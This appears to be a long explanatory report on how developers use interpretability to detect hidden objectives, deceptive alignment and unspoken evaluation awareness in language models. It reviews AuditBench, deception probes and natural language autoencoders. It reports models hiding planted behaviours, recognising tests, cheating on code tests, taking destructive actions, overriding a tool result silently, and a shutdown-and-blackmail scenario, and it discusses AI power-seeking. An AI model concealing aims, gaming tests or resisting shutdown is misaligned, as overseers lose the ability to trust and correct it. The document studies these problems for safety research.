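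These investigations resemble the case of the refused loan, because developers want to explain one action after it has happened. Lindsey says they also need to explain the causes to the public in a way people can follow. Unlike in the loan case, the developer now needs the explanation too, and the model may have tried to hide what it did.

The team also studies basic scientific questions, including how models think and how the effects of training carry over to new situations. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers who understood why could better predict what a new round of training would do.

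Despite this change, Anthropic is still trying to understand models. Its *Research* page describes the team's subject as how large language models work internally, "as a foundation for AI safety". The change is also compatible with Amodei's target for 2027, because a team might learn to detect most problems without being able to explain the whole model. In April 2025, Amodei said that solid evidence of deception in the real world was still missing. By the end of 2026 the team had real incidents to explain, and this work was more immediate than the complete account it used to pursue.

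### Why developers began to ask

Unlike the pneumonia model, a general-purpose language model can write software, give medical advice or operate a computer, so its developers have more to consider about what it might do with its abilities.

However, Olah already held the developers' goals in 2019, when his team's examples came from image classifiers, so those goals cannot have come from general-purpose models. An image classifier that mistakes pets for rifles may cause an accident. General-purpose models made the goals more urgent because they can also take harmful actions that a classifier can't, such as creating fake accounts.

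The theory of deceptive alignment raised the question of whether a model is only pretending to be well behaved during training, which few users had reason to ask. A model that is pretending can give the same good answers as one that is not, so its trainers cannot tell the two apart by collecting more answers. They therefore have a reason to look inside the model even when nothing has gone wrong, whereas a loan applicant usually wants an explanation only after being refused.

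The people stating the goals had also changed. Olah, Nanda, Amodei and Lindsey all worked for companies that train large models when they wrote or spoke. These companies decide when to release a model, so they need evidence about the model as a whole. They also have access to its weights. Orgad, Barez and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that most interpretability methods require direct access to weights and activations, and that the powerful models that cause the most concern are often proprietary.

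This has partly defeated one of Olah's hopes. In 2019 he thought interpretability could appeal to researchers without much computing power, because it would keep them relevant when only a few laboratories could train the largest models. Those researchers can study models with public weights, but for many of the most powerful models they have to rely on whatever access the developer gives them, or on the developer's own account.

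### New goals beside the old ones

The statements above are weak evidence that the field shifted from users to developers. Nearly all of them come from people who already cared about the safety of advanced AI, and the Singapore group chose that subject in advance. They show what these people wanted from interpretability, but others may still have wanted explanations of individual decisions.

Other researchers were still working on such explanations in 2025. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace this work back to MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that could explain its advice. Most of the co-authors work in fields such as management, economics and information systems. They list five purposes for explanations:

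- persuading people to accept and adopt a system
- justifying individual decisions
- exposing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it
- improving models
- helping everyone involved learn about the world, their business or the model

These purposes do not include finding out whether a model is pretending to be well behaved. Lipton's readers would have been familiar with many of them.

Martens and colleagues also show why one explanation can't serve everybody. Developers may want detail that would overwhelm a customer, while a simplified version may not satisfy a regulator. Some interests also conflict. In one of their examples, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had an income above $3,000, had spent ten more years in her job and had asked for $100,000 less. The bank deliberately leaves out that the model would also have approved her if she were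 a man.

A developer could meet every safety goal in this section without helping that applicant. If Anthropic's team proved that a model had no hidden objective and would never attack anyone, the applicant would still not know why the bank refused her, and the model might still discriminate against women. The newer goals therefore can't simply have replaced the older ones.

Legal requirements sustain that demand. Orgad and colleagues note that the European Union's data protection rules restrict automated decisions with significant effects on people and require safeguards, including a right to human intervention. The EU's newer AI Act requires explainability for high-risk systems, and its Article 86 concerns a right to an explanation of individual decisions. An amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on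 AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the *National Law Review*.

These facts are consistent with a second community adding its own goals alongside those of the first. Calling the earlier audience "users" is somewhat imprecise, though, because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had already counted data scientists among the audiences for explanations, and Martens and colleagues complain that researchers in explainable AI often follow their own interests instead of the needs of people who use the systems. Developers were asking questions from the start, and by 2019 some of them had begun to ask about deception and catastrophe as well as error.

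The two communities also overlap. Barez contributed to the Singapore document and, with Orgad and colleagues, wrote *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a May 2026 position paper that tries to apply one standard to both sets of goals. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. They judge it by how precisely researchers describe the action and how well they have tested whether it helps. Saying that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both.

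Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider safety the only goal worth pursuing and worry that using interpretability to improve performance could speed up dangerous AI. They prefer "a broader framework centered on human users" that includes both safety and performance. Their list of audiences shows that by users they mean anyone who acts on an explanation.

| Audience | What they might do | What they need |
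|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | Choose training data, or remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points and ways to change behaviour |
| Engineers who deploy models | Fix failures in a particular application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Experts such as doctors | Check the reasoning and adjust how they work | Explanations in the terms of their own field |
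| End users | Accept or override an output | A simple reason in ordinary words, and ways to steer the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules on compliance and transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

Orgad and colleagues still give safety a special place in this framework. They argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is trying to achieve. They also say that using interpretability to verify the absence of dangerous mechanisms is "currently largely unsolved", even for models with public weights. Their argument supports the need for better methods, but it is not evidence that current methods are adequate.

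Their standard is demanding for both communities. Researchers who offer a way to change a model's behaviour should compare it with simpler options, such as rewording the prompt or training the model further. Those who offer explanations to doctors or other users should test whether the explanations improve people's decisions. Earlier studies suggest that they do not reliably do so. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

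## Hidden objectives and deception: what is to be detected and why behaviour may not show it

Researchers use "deception" for several things, and a tool that detects one may miss the others. Some involve only a single answer, while others involve an aim that a model keeps across many conversations. Such persistent aims are developers' main reason to examine a model's internals.

### Mistakes, lies and concealed aims

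Suppose again that a medical model secretly favours one company's drugs. The table uses this invented model to separate six terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | The model says something untrue | It gives an outdated dose because the guideline changed after its training | One answer |
| Lie | The model says something it believes to be untrue | It knows the right dose but gives a wrong one because a prompt tells it to deceive | One answer |
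| Strategic deception | The model tries to make someone believe something false in order to bring about an outcome | It tells a doctor that a rival drug is unsafe so that the doctor will prescribe the favoured one | One answer or a series of actions, and the purpose behind them |
| Hidden objective | An undisclosed aim influences the model's behaviour | It favours the company's drugs in many conversations and never says so | A standing aim |
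| Deceptive alignment | The model behaves as its trainers wish because it is playing along with training | It recommends drugs fairly until release, because it expects the trainers to remove any favouritism they notice | A standing aim |
| Unspoken evaluation awareness | The model recognises a test without saying so | It recognises a case as an exam question and simply answers it | One interaction |

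Whether a false answer is a lie or a mistake depends on what the model believes, which the answer alone doesn't reveal. Researchers usually infer the belief from the model's other answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes how this works in one setting of Liars' Bench, a dataset for testing lie detectors, where the model judges whether simple statements are true. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and judges the same statement correctly without those instructions.

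Strategic deception also requires a purpose. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) contrast an opossum, which plays dead by instinct, with a poker player, who bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. Smith et al. think a model that has learned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum. It responds to the name and needn't be trying to make Alice believe anything.

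A model can pursue a hidden objective without lying. The medical model, for example, could promote its favoured drugs by making only true statements about them. A model can also lie because a user asked it to, without any aim of its own. Deceptive alignment requires more than an ability to lie. Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, reserves the word "deceptive" for models that understand something about their training and use that understanding to manipulate the training.

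An honest model can notice that it is being tested, but noticing could also allow a model to behave well only when someone is checking. A model's unprompted comments are a poor guide to how often it notices. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Anyone who counted only the unprompted comments would have concluded that awareness had fallen from the older model to the newer one.

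### Trust in a model that may conceal

Lipton's hospital could decide how far to trust a model by comparing its mistakes with a doctor's. This works only if the model makes the same kinds of mistake on later patients. A model with a concealed aim might do well on test cases because it recognises them as tests, and the better it is at recognising them, the less the hospital would learn from the comparison.

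In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) considers an extreme version of this problem. He asks how developers could make sure that an advanced AI would refuse to seize power even if it had a real chance of success. Developers can't safely test this directly, because a failure might leave nobody able to try again. They have to use the AI's behaviour on safe inputs to predict what it would do on "dangerous inputs", where going rogue could work.

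Carlsmith divides the available tools into behavioural science, which studies what an AI does, and transparency tools, which give people some access to how it thinks. People mostly rely on behavioural science to understand one another, and an AI is in some ways easier to study this way. Researchers can quickly run it on a vast range of inputs, isolate the details that lead it to blackmail someone, for example, and watch how its behaviour changes during training.

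Carlsmith's transparency tools include interpretability, new kinds of AI that people could understand from the start, and reading an AI's written reasoning, although the last is a black-box method.

Carlsmith's plan has four steps. First, developers get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs. Second, they make sure it isn't faking its good behaviour there. Third, they study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they can rightly expect it to follow instructions on dangerous inputs too. Finally, they give it instructions that rule out going rogue. Carlsmith considers the second step the hardest, because an AI scheming for power will try to act just like a safe one. If it is good enough at this, it is hard to identify by studying its behaviour.

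### The argument for looking inside

The argument for using white-box methods to find hidden aims has five premises:

1. Two models with different aims can behave alike on every test that developers give them.
2. Developers may be unable to present the inputs on which the models would differ, or a model may recognise the tests.
3. Behaviour in tests therefore leaves a model's aim undetermined.
4. The difference in aim must exist somewhere in the models' computation.
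5. Developers can recognise it there.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal version of the first three. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about what a model aims at, and let *E* be a finite set of tests. Each hypothesis assigns a probability *P* to every set of results *D* that the tests could produce. The tests cannot tell the hypotheses apart if

*P*_θ(*D*) = *P*_θ′(*D*) for every possible *D*.

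Repeating the tests would not help. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by *P*_θ(*D*) / *P*_θ′(*D*), and that ratio is always 1 here, so the developers' odds stay the same.

Two different aims can satisfy the equation if the model detects a sign that it is being tested, such as the format of a question, and acts differently without it. Santos-Grueiro produced a small example by training Meta's language model Llama-3.2-3B with ordinary methods. The model complied perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one.

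This result limits what tests can prove, but Santos-Grueiro stresses that tests remain informative. They can expose failures and rule out every hypothesis that predicts results other than those observed. Santos-Grueiro infers that verifying a model's aim would require information beyond its inputs and outputs. The proof does not show that anyone could find and understand that information, so the last two premises need separate support.

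### Models that give themselves away

Real models often reveal what they are doing, which casts doubt on the idea that models with different aims would behave alike. Smith and colleagues describe a prompt that asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, states that a correct answer would help to build a weapon, and tells the model to answer with a single letter. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan.

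In late 2025 Smith and colleagues wrote that models reliably put their deceptive intentions into words and struggled to carry out complex deceptions without doing so. If models always did this, developers would have little need to look inside them. *principles for picking practical interpretability projects* proposes as a rule of thumb that when a behaviour is easy to elicit and detect, interpretability is unlikely to beat the best ordinary training methods at fixing it.

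But developers can count only the models that leak. Carlsmith points out that the schemers they catch may be the incompetent ones, or those desperate enough to risk exposure. Smith and colleagues expect leaks to become less reliable, because future models might reason more between written words, write in code or stop reasoning in words altogether. Lindsey's account of newer models suggests that this shift away from written reasoning has begun. Leaks therefore help developers find some hidden aims, but the absence of a leak is weak evidence that a model has none.

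### Better and more realistic tests

Developers can also improve their tests. They can vary the wording, copy real conversations and use other AI systems to search for inputs that cause bad behaviour. Carlsmith discusses an especially ambitious test, the "fake rogue option", which leads an AI to believe, falsely, that it has an opportunity to go rogue. If this worked in general, developers could safely learn how the AI would act on dangerous inputs.

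Carlsmith doesn't think developers can count on fooling an AI with fake opportunities. An AI that is cleverer than its testers may see through them and wait for a real one. Some situations, such as a world transformed by new technology, are also much harder to fake than to recognise as fake.

Current tests can already look unrealistic to models. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to meet various prompts in actual use. Some prompts came from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and others from real applications. All the models except Gemma found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible. When asked to guess the job of the person behind a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered AI safety researcher or AI engineer. These questions may themselves have made the models suspicious, so the answers don't prove that the models had noticed anything while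 doing the original task.

Evidence from activations avoids this difficulty. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell evaluations from ordinary use. At each model's best layer, the probes scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In more than 93.9% of samples, a judge found that the model had expressed no awareness of being tested. The probes show that the models represent a difference between the two kinds of prompt, but they may not show that the models conclude "this is a test" each time.

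Models' ability to recognise tests matters to the argument only if it changes their behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on open models' answers, and another in which similar changes altered how often models took covert actions. Developers thus have good evidence that models can recognise tests, but much less evidence that they usually exploit this ability.

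Even perfect test results would cover only a finite set of inputs, but people often make confident judgements from such evidence. Carlsmith is sure that his friend Bob wouldn't kill him, although Bob has never had a good opportunity. Why should we need to examine an AI's internals before trusting it, if Carlsmith can trust Bob without scanning his brain?

Part of the answer is that people understand Bob through introspection and long experience of other humans. They have far less experience of AI systems, which may think in unfamiliar ways. Carlsmith still suspects that, if an AI of roughly human ability had the option to take over the world, people could soon have better grounds for trusting it than for trusting a human in the same position. But that might not be good enough, since few humans would deserve such trust. The premise about undetermined aims is therefore correct that behaviour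 cannot prove what an AI's aims are, but behaviour can still give some reason for confidence.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that without reliable ways to detect deception, people can't trust evaluations to show how a model is really disposed to behave.

### Whether there is an aim to find

If two models with the same architecture would respond differently to some input, their weights must differ. In this weak sense, the difference in aim must exist inside the models, but developers have to identify which part of the difference in weights concerns the aim.

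Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, ask how descriptions such as "it is deceiving us" relate to descriptions of an algorithm, since the two might not match neatly. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is a giant table of stored replies. Some replies might be deceptive, but nothing in the table would identify them as such. They also mention a chess program that often makes a certain kind of attack. An opponent could learn to expect the attack, yet the program might contain no component for it, because each move comes from a separate search through possible positions.

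Smith and colleagues don't think real language models work in exactly these ways. A table that stored every possible answer would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A model that deceives people in many unfamiliar situations has to infer what they believe and what would mislead them. This makes some recurring mechanism plausible, though Smith and colleagues treat its existence as an open empirical question. They expect simpler, reflex-like deceptions to have separate mechanisms with little in common.

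Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The actions alone wouldn't show this awareness, because a model might take them by mistake. The awareness isn't evidence of a hidden objective, since the model was pursuing the user's goal.

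A hidden aim could be harder to find than such a state. Hubinger warns that deception might occur in parts of a model that nobody understands, or in interactions between parts that people understand individually. A model that knew about interpretability tools could also make itself harder to catch by rarely thinking about deception. Carlsmith adds that some of what networks compute may have no explanation short enough for a person to understand.

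### The ground-truth problem

Developers can't tell whether a deception detector works unless they have examples they already know to be deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough examples of strategic deception, and that this shortage is the main obstacle to progress.

They explain the difficulty through the connection between an agent's beliefs, wants and actions. Someone who knows two of these can often infer the third. Biologists can guess that an animal wants food or safety, so they can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, researchers are often unsure of both its beliefs and its wants. In a plain conversation, the model also takes no actions that might contradict its words.

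A model may mislead without planning to. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The artificial data rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to conceal its bias from the monitor, which would be strategic deception, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording without being aware of the reason.

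A false statement made in role-play also may not be deception. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent reporting to the American president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that every document was safe, and described its own rigid posture and steady gaze as a novelist might. MASK would label this reply dishonest, but an author who writes a lying character isn't deceiving the reader.

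A prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini give up this identity. Telling it only to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie. Datasets that label a reply as a lie because it contradicts what the model says about itself elsewhere may therefore count such mistakes as lies.

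Smith and colleagues considered several ways round these problems. Researchers could aim to detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could take labels from written reasoning, but then any deception the model didn't write down would be labelled honest. They could train false beliefs into a model, but would have to check that it had adopted them. They could also train detectors on simple lies. These detectors may work on strategic deception, but nobody can confirm that without examples of it.

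A probe that scores well at detecting lies might only be detecting an instruction to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) applied probes to inserted replies that made no claim either way, so no reply was more of a lie than another. The probes could still identify which instructions the model had received. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight earlier probes and notes that some "deception" probes had in effect been trained on examples of lying.

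*Telling FIBS* (2026) is more hopeful, reporting that probes can detect sabotage and catch deception that models don't put into words. The probes were trained on 28 varied families of examples, with an estimated 0.74% of labels wrong. That estimate relies on another model, Claude Fable 5, to judge whether a statement is false in its context. It suggests that the labels for falsehood are consistent, but it doesn't establish whether a model intended to deceive. The study also tested its probes on models with hidden goals, while *Did you lie?* (2026) used test models with verified beliefs. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that researchers there gave their highest rating to a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task and another tries to catch it.

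Donnelly and colleagues addressed the same problem for unspoken evaluation awareness. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. The symbol gave them a label for whether the model had recognised an evaluation in each case. As a check, they told the model that it was being evaluated, and the share of answers with the symbol rose from 5.0% to 94.3% on one set of harmful requests. When they told it that it was not being evaluated, the share fell below 1% on every test set where they tried this.

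They then tried to use tools built on the original model to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They scored the predictions by AUC, the measure used for the pneumonia models, on which 0.5 is chance. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts, and an activation oracle reached 0.632 with the best question. The Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words, reached 0.717. These are the best results from many variants, so they probably overstate how well the methods work.

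The experiment covers only one model, and its label has limits. The symbol appeared mostly on prompts that looked like exam questions and seldom on harmful requests, even though the original model sometimes remarked that such requests might be tests of its behaviour.

The ground-truth problem affects both black-box and white-box methods. An investigator who asks a model "did you just lie?" also needs known lies to measure how well the question detects lying. The problem weakens the premise that developers can recognise a hidden aim, but it gives no reason to trust ordinary tests more.

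### Two models that pass every test

Two medical models might give the same answers on every test, even though Model A recommends drugs on their merits and Model B favours one company, but only when it believes nobody is checking. What observation could tell them apart?

If the two models would act alike on every possible input, including all those they meet after release, it is unclear whether they have different aims. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief or a desire to the extent that this helps to predict its behaviour, so on their view there would be no difference in aims to detect. Some philosophers would disagree, because they think a belief depends on what the system represents inside. Either way, each patient would receive the same treatment from both models, so the argument for looking inside matters in practice when the models differ on inputs outside the tests.

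A single test input that Model B mistook for real use would be enough to distinguish the models. Developers might find one by making their tests more like real hospital conversations, or the difference might first appear in conversations with patients after release, when it would cause real harm.

Comparing activations would be harder, because two separately trained models differ in many ways unrelated to favouritism. Finding that Model B recognises tests wouldn't be enough to distinguish them either, since Model A may recognise tests too. The models differ in how this recognition affects their recommendations.

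Developers could try to suppress the recognition and run the tests again. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda suggested that developers might use interpretability to disable a model's ability to think about whether it is being tested. If Model B then began to recommend the company's drugs while Model A did not, developers would have good evidence that the two models have different aims. Donnelly and colleagues tried a related intervention, adding a steering vector for real use to their model. The symbol's frequency fell from 63.2% to 37.9% on one set of reasoning problems, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on a set of exam questions. A partial effect like this could leave Model B's behaviour unchanged. Carlsmith mentions the cruder option of adding random noise to a model's weights or activations to see whether concealed tendencies emerge.

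Both interventions use white-box access to produce behaviour that anyone can see, which would help developers convince other people. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals has to rest at least partly on behaviour. A suspicious thought would be more convincing evidence if it also predicted what the model did.

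The task is harder if Model B's favouritism depends on a rare illness that appears in none of the tests. Suppressing the model's recognition of tests would not change its behaviour on them, and its activations on the test cases might not reveal the aim. Developers would have to come across the illness by chance or find the aim in the weights. Nanda no longer expects researchers to understand enough of a model to be very confident that the rest contains no deception.

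## What audits of language models have found

An audit of a language model is a search for behaviour or aims that its developers did not intend or that the model doesn't disclose. Nobody knows how many hidden aims a released model has, so researchers mostly test their methods on models in which they have planted something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which four teams of people searched a model for a planted objective, and three found it. But people who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise, so it is hard to compare many tools this way.

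### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, replaces the human auditors with an AI agent that can repeat the search as often as needed. It contains 56 models with 14 different planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only with a particular topic or user. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. Another gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally.

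All of the main test models started as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. To teach each behaviour, they trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An automated interrogator extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove anything revealing. The milder version of this training had the models imitate the rewritten answers, and the stricter version also penalised the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession produced 56 models.

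The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under audit and give it instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and configuration, for a total of more than 11,000.

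With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. It often didn't need the model to confess, because a model that flatters everyone will do the same when talking to the auditor.

The three most successful tools were black-box methods that make a model write something other than its usual replies:

- **Text completion** gives the model a piece of raw text, without the formatting of a chat, and lets it continue.
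- **User sampling** makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- **Prefilling** supplies the first words of the model's answer.

When the agent operated these tools by itself, they were no better than chat, with success rates between 34.5% and 35.0%. When a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results, the rates rose to 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for user sampling and 51.6% for prefilling.

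User sampling worked well on the models that praised Anthropic researchers. When these models had to write a user's message, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to test how the models treated people from different AI companies. Among models given the milder confession training, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained model and 14 of 16 audits of the conversation-trained one. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

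The five white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering vector, and the logit lens, which shows what word a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Milder training against confession | Stricter training against confession |
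|---|---|---|
| From documents | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| From conversations | Success changed by about 1 point | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

White-box tools sometimes greatly improved the agent's success rate. With chat alone, the agent identified the model trained on documents to oppose AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, after seeing features for AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with text completion and 15 with prefilling, both of which used a helper model and needed no access to activations.

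Much of the black-box tools' lead also came from the document-trained models. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits of these models after the milder confession training and 82.6% after the stricter training. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 may well write similar documents when given raw text to continue, so training on documents probably favoured this tool. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stricter training, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

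These results support using black-box tools first on models like those in AuditBench, but they give little reason to expect any of the 12 tools to work on a model that has learned to conceal its behaviour well.

### Why a useful tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence in a separate test and still not help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. For example, it never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it without a helper. When the agent could prefill the model's responses, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway.

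Other tools distracted the agent. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have. The agent investigated these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%, from 35.5% with chat alone.

Petri, an automated auditing program, caused a similar problem. It holds long conversations with a model and summarises the most worrying ones. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. They identified models that defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for agents that could only chat with the model. But they identified models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 for chat alone. The overall success rate with Petri was 30.9%.

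The agent could also see relevant evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which were closely related to the cheating. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked how the model handled tests, though checking the right hypothesis would have been easier than thinking of it.

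AuditBench therefore measures a tool together with the agent that uses it. A more capable agent might get more from the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper programs to matter less as agents improve. A low score for sparse autoencoders is good evidence that Haiku 4.5 could not benefit from their output, but weaker evidence that it contained nothing useful.

### Turning activations into text

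Natural language autoencoders describe activations in words, which removes one step of interpretation. One copy of the model under study, the verbalizer, writes an explanation of an activation, and a second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Without this training, some early attempts produced garbled text. The researchers then rewarded the verbalizer for explanations that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately.

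This reward does not require an explanation to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that people would misread. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

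Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

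In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Deception came up in the explanations only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. To check part of this account, they traced which components influenced the answer, much as Lindsey and colleagues did in the preeclampsia case. The trace confirmed that the model had calculated 491 in advance and gave this more weight than the tool's result.

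The method also suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognised tests without saying so. In one simulation, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and in one transcript its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the method's explanation of its activations described the situation as a "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

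Anthropic reports signs of such awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned it there. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. In ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them, it was below 1%.

No one can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure of this belief changed when the belief should have changed. The measure rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote test questions as more natural requests, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 sets of questions.

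These checks are good evidence that the method detects something related to evaluation awareness, but they don't show that the percentages are accurate. The researchers examined 50 randomly chosen tokens in each transcript and counted a transcript as aware if any explanation mentioned a test, so a different sample size would have given a different figure. On the blackmail test, the method found awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing.

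### How natural language autoencoders performed in an audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the method could reveal a hidden aim by using it on the model from the 2025 exercise. That model is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. The habits share one aim, which is to do whatever the model predicts will get a high score from the reward model, a second model that scores answers during training.

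Invented documents about an Oxford study supplied the motive by listing 52 supposed biases of reward models. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model knew its habits exploited these biases, not just find the habits.

An agent with a natural language autoencoder won between 12% and 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without the autoencoder won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and then read an explanation that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

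In an earlier study, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same invented documents as the model, but failed when its training data excluded those documents. This suggested that the tool mainly helped them search for incriminating text. The natural language autoencoder worked after training only on general text, although both of its modules began as copies of the altered model and so already contained some information from the documents.

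The improvement over the other tools is large, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts. It also did not find significantly more of the odd habits. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no advantage. The new method therefore helped most when the training data was unavailable, or when there was so much of it that agents looked in the wrong place.

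### Invented explanations

The explanations often contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too inconsistent to be used to verify individual claims.

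These findings concern the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. Explanations of what the model was thinking are much harder to check. The verbalizer is itself a language model, and it might infer a plausible thought that the activation doesn't contain. Researchers can't identify which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a particular phrase.

Anthropic therefore looks for independent evidence before fully trusting an explanation. In the Russian case, that evidence came from the training data. In a simpler test, Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This supports the claim that the explanation described the plan,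 though the partial success suggests that the explanation missed some of it.

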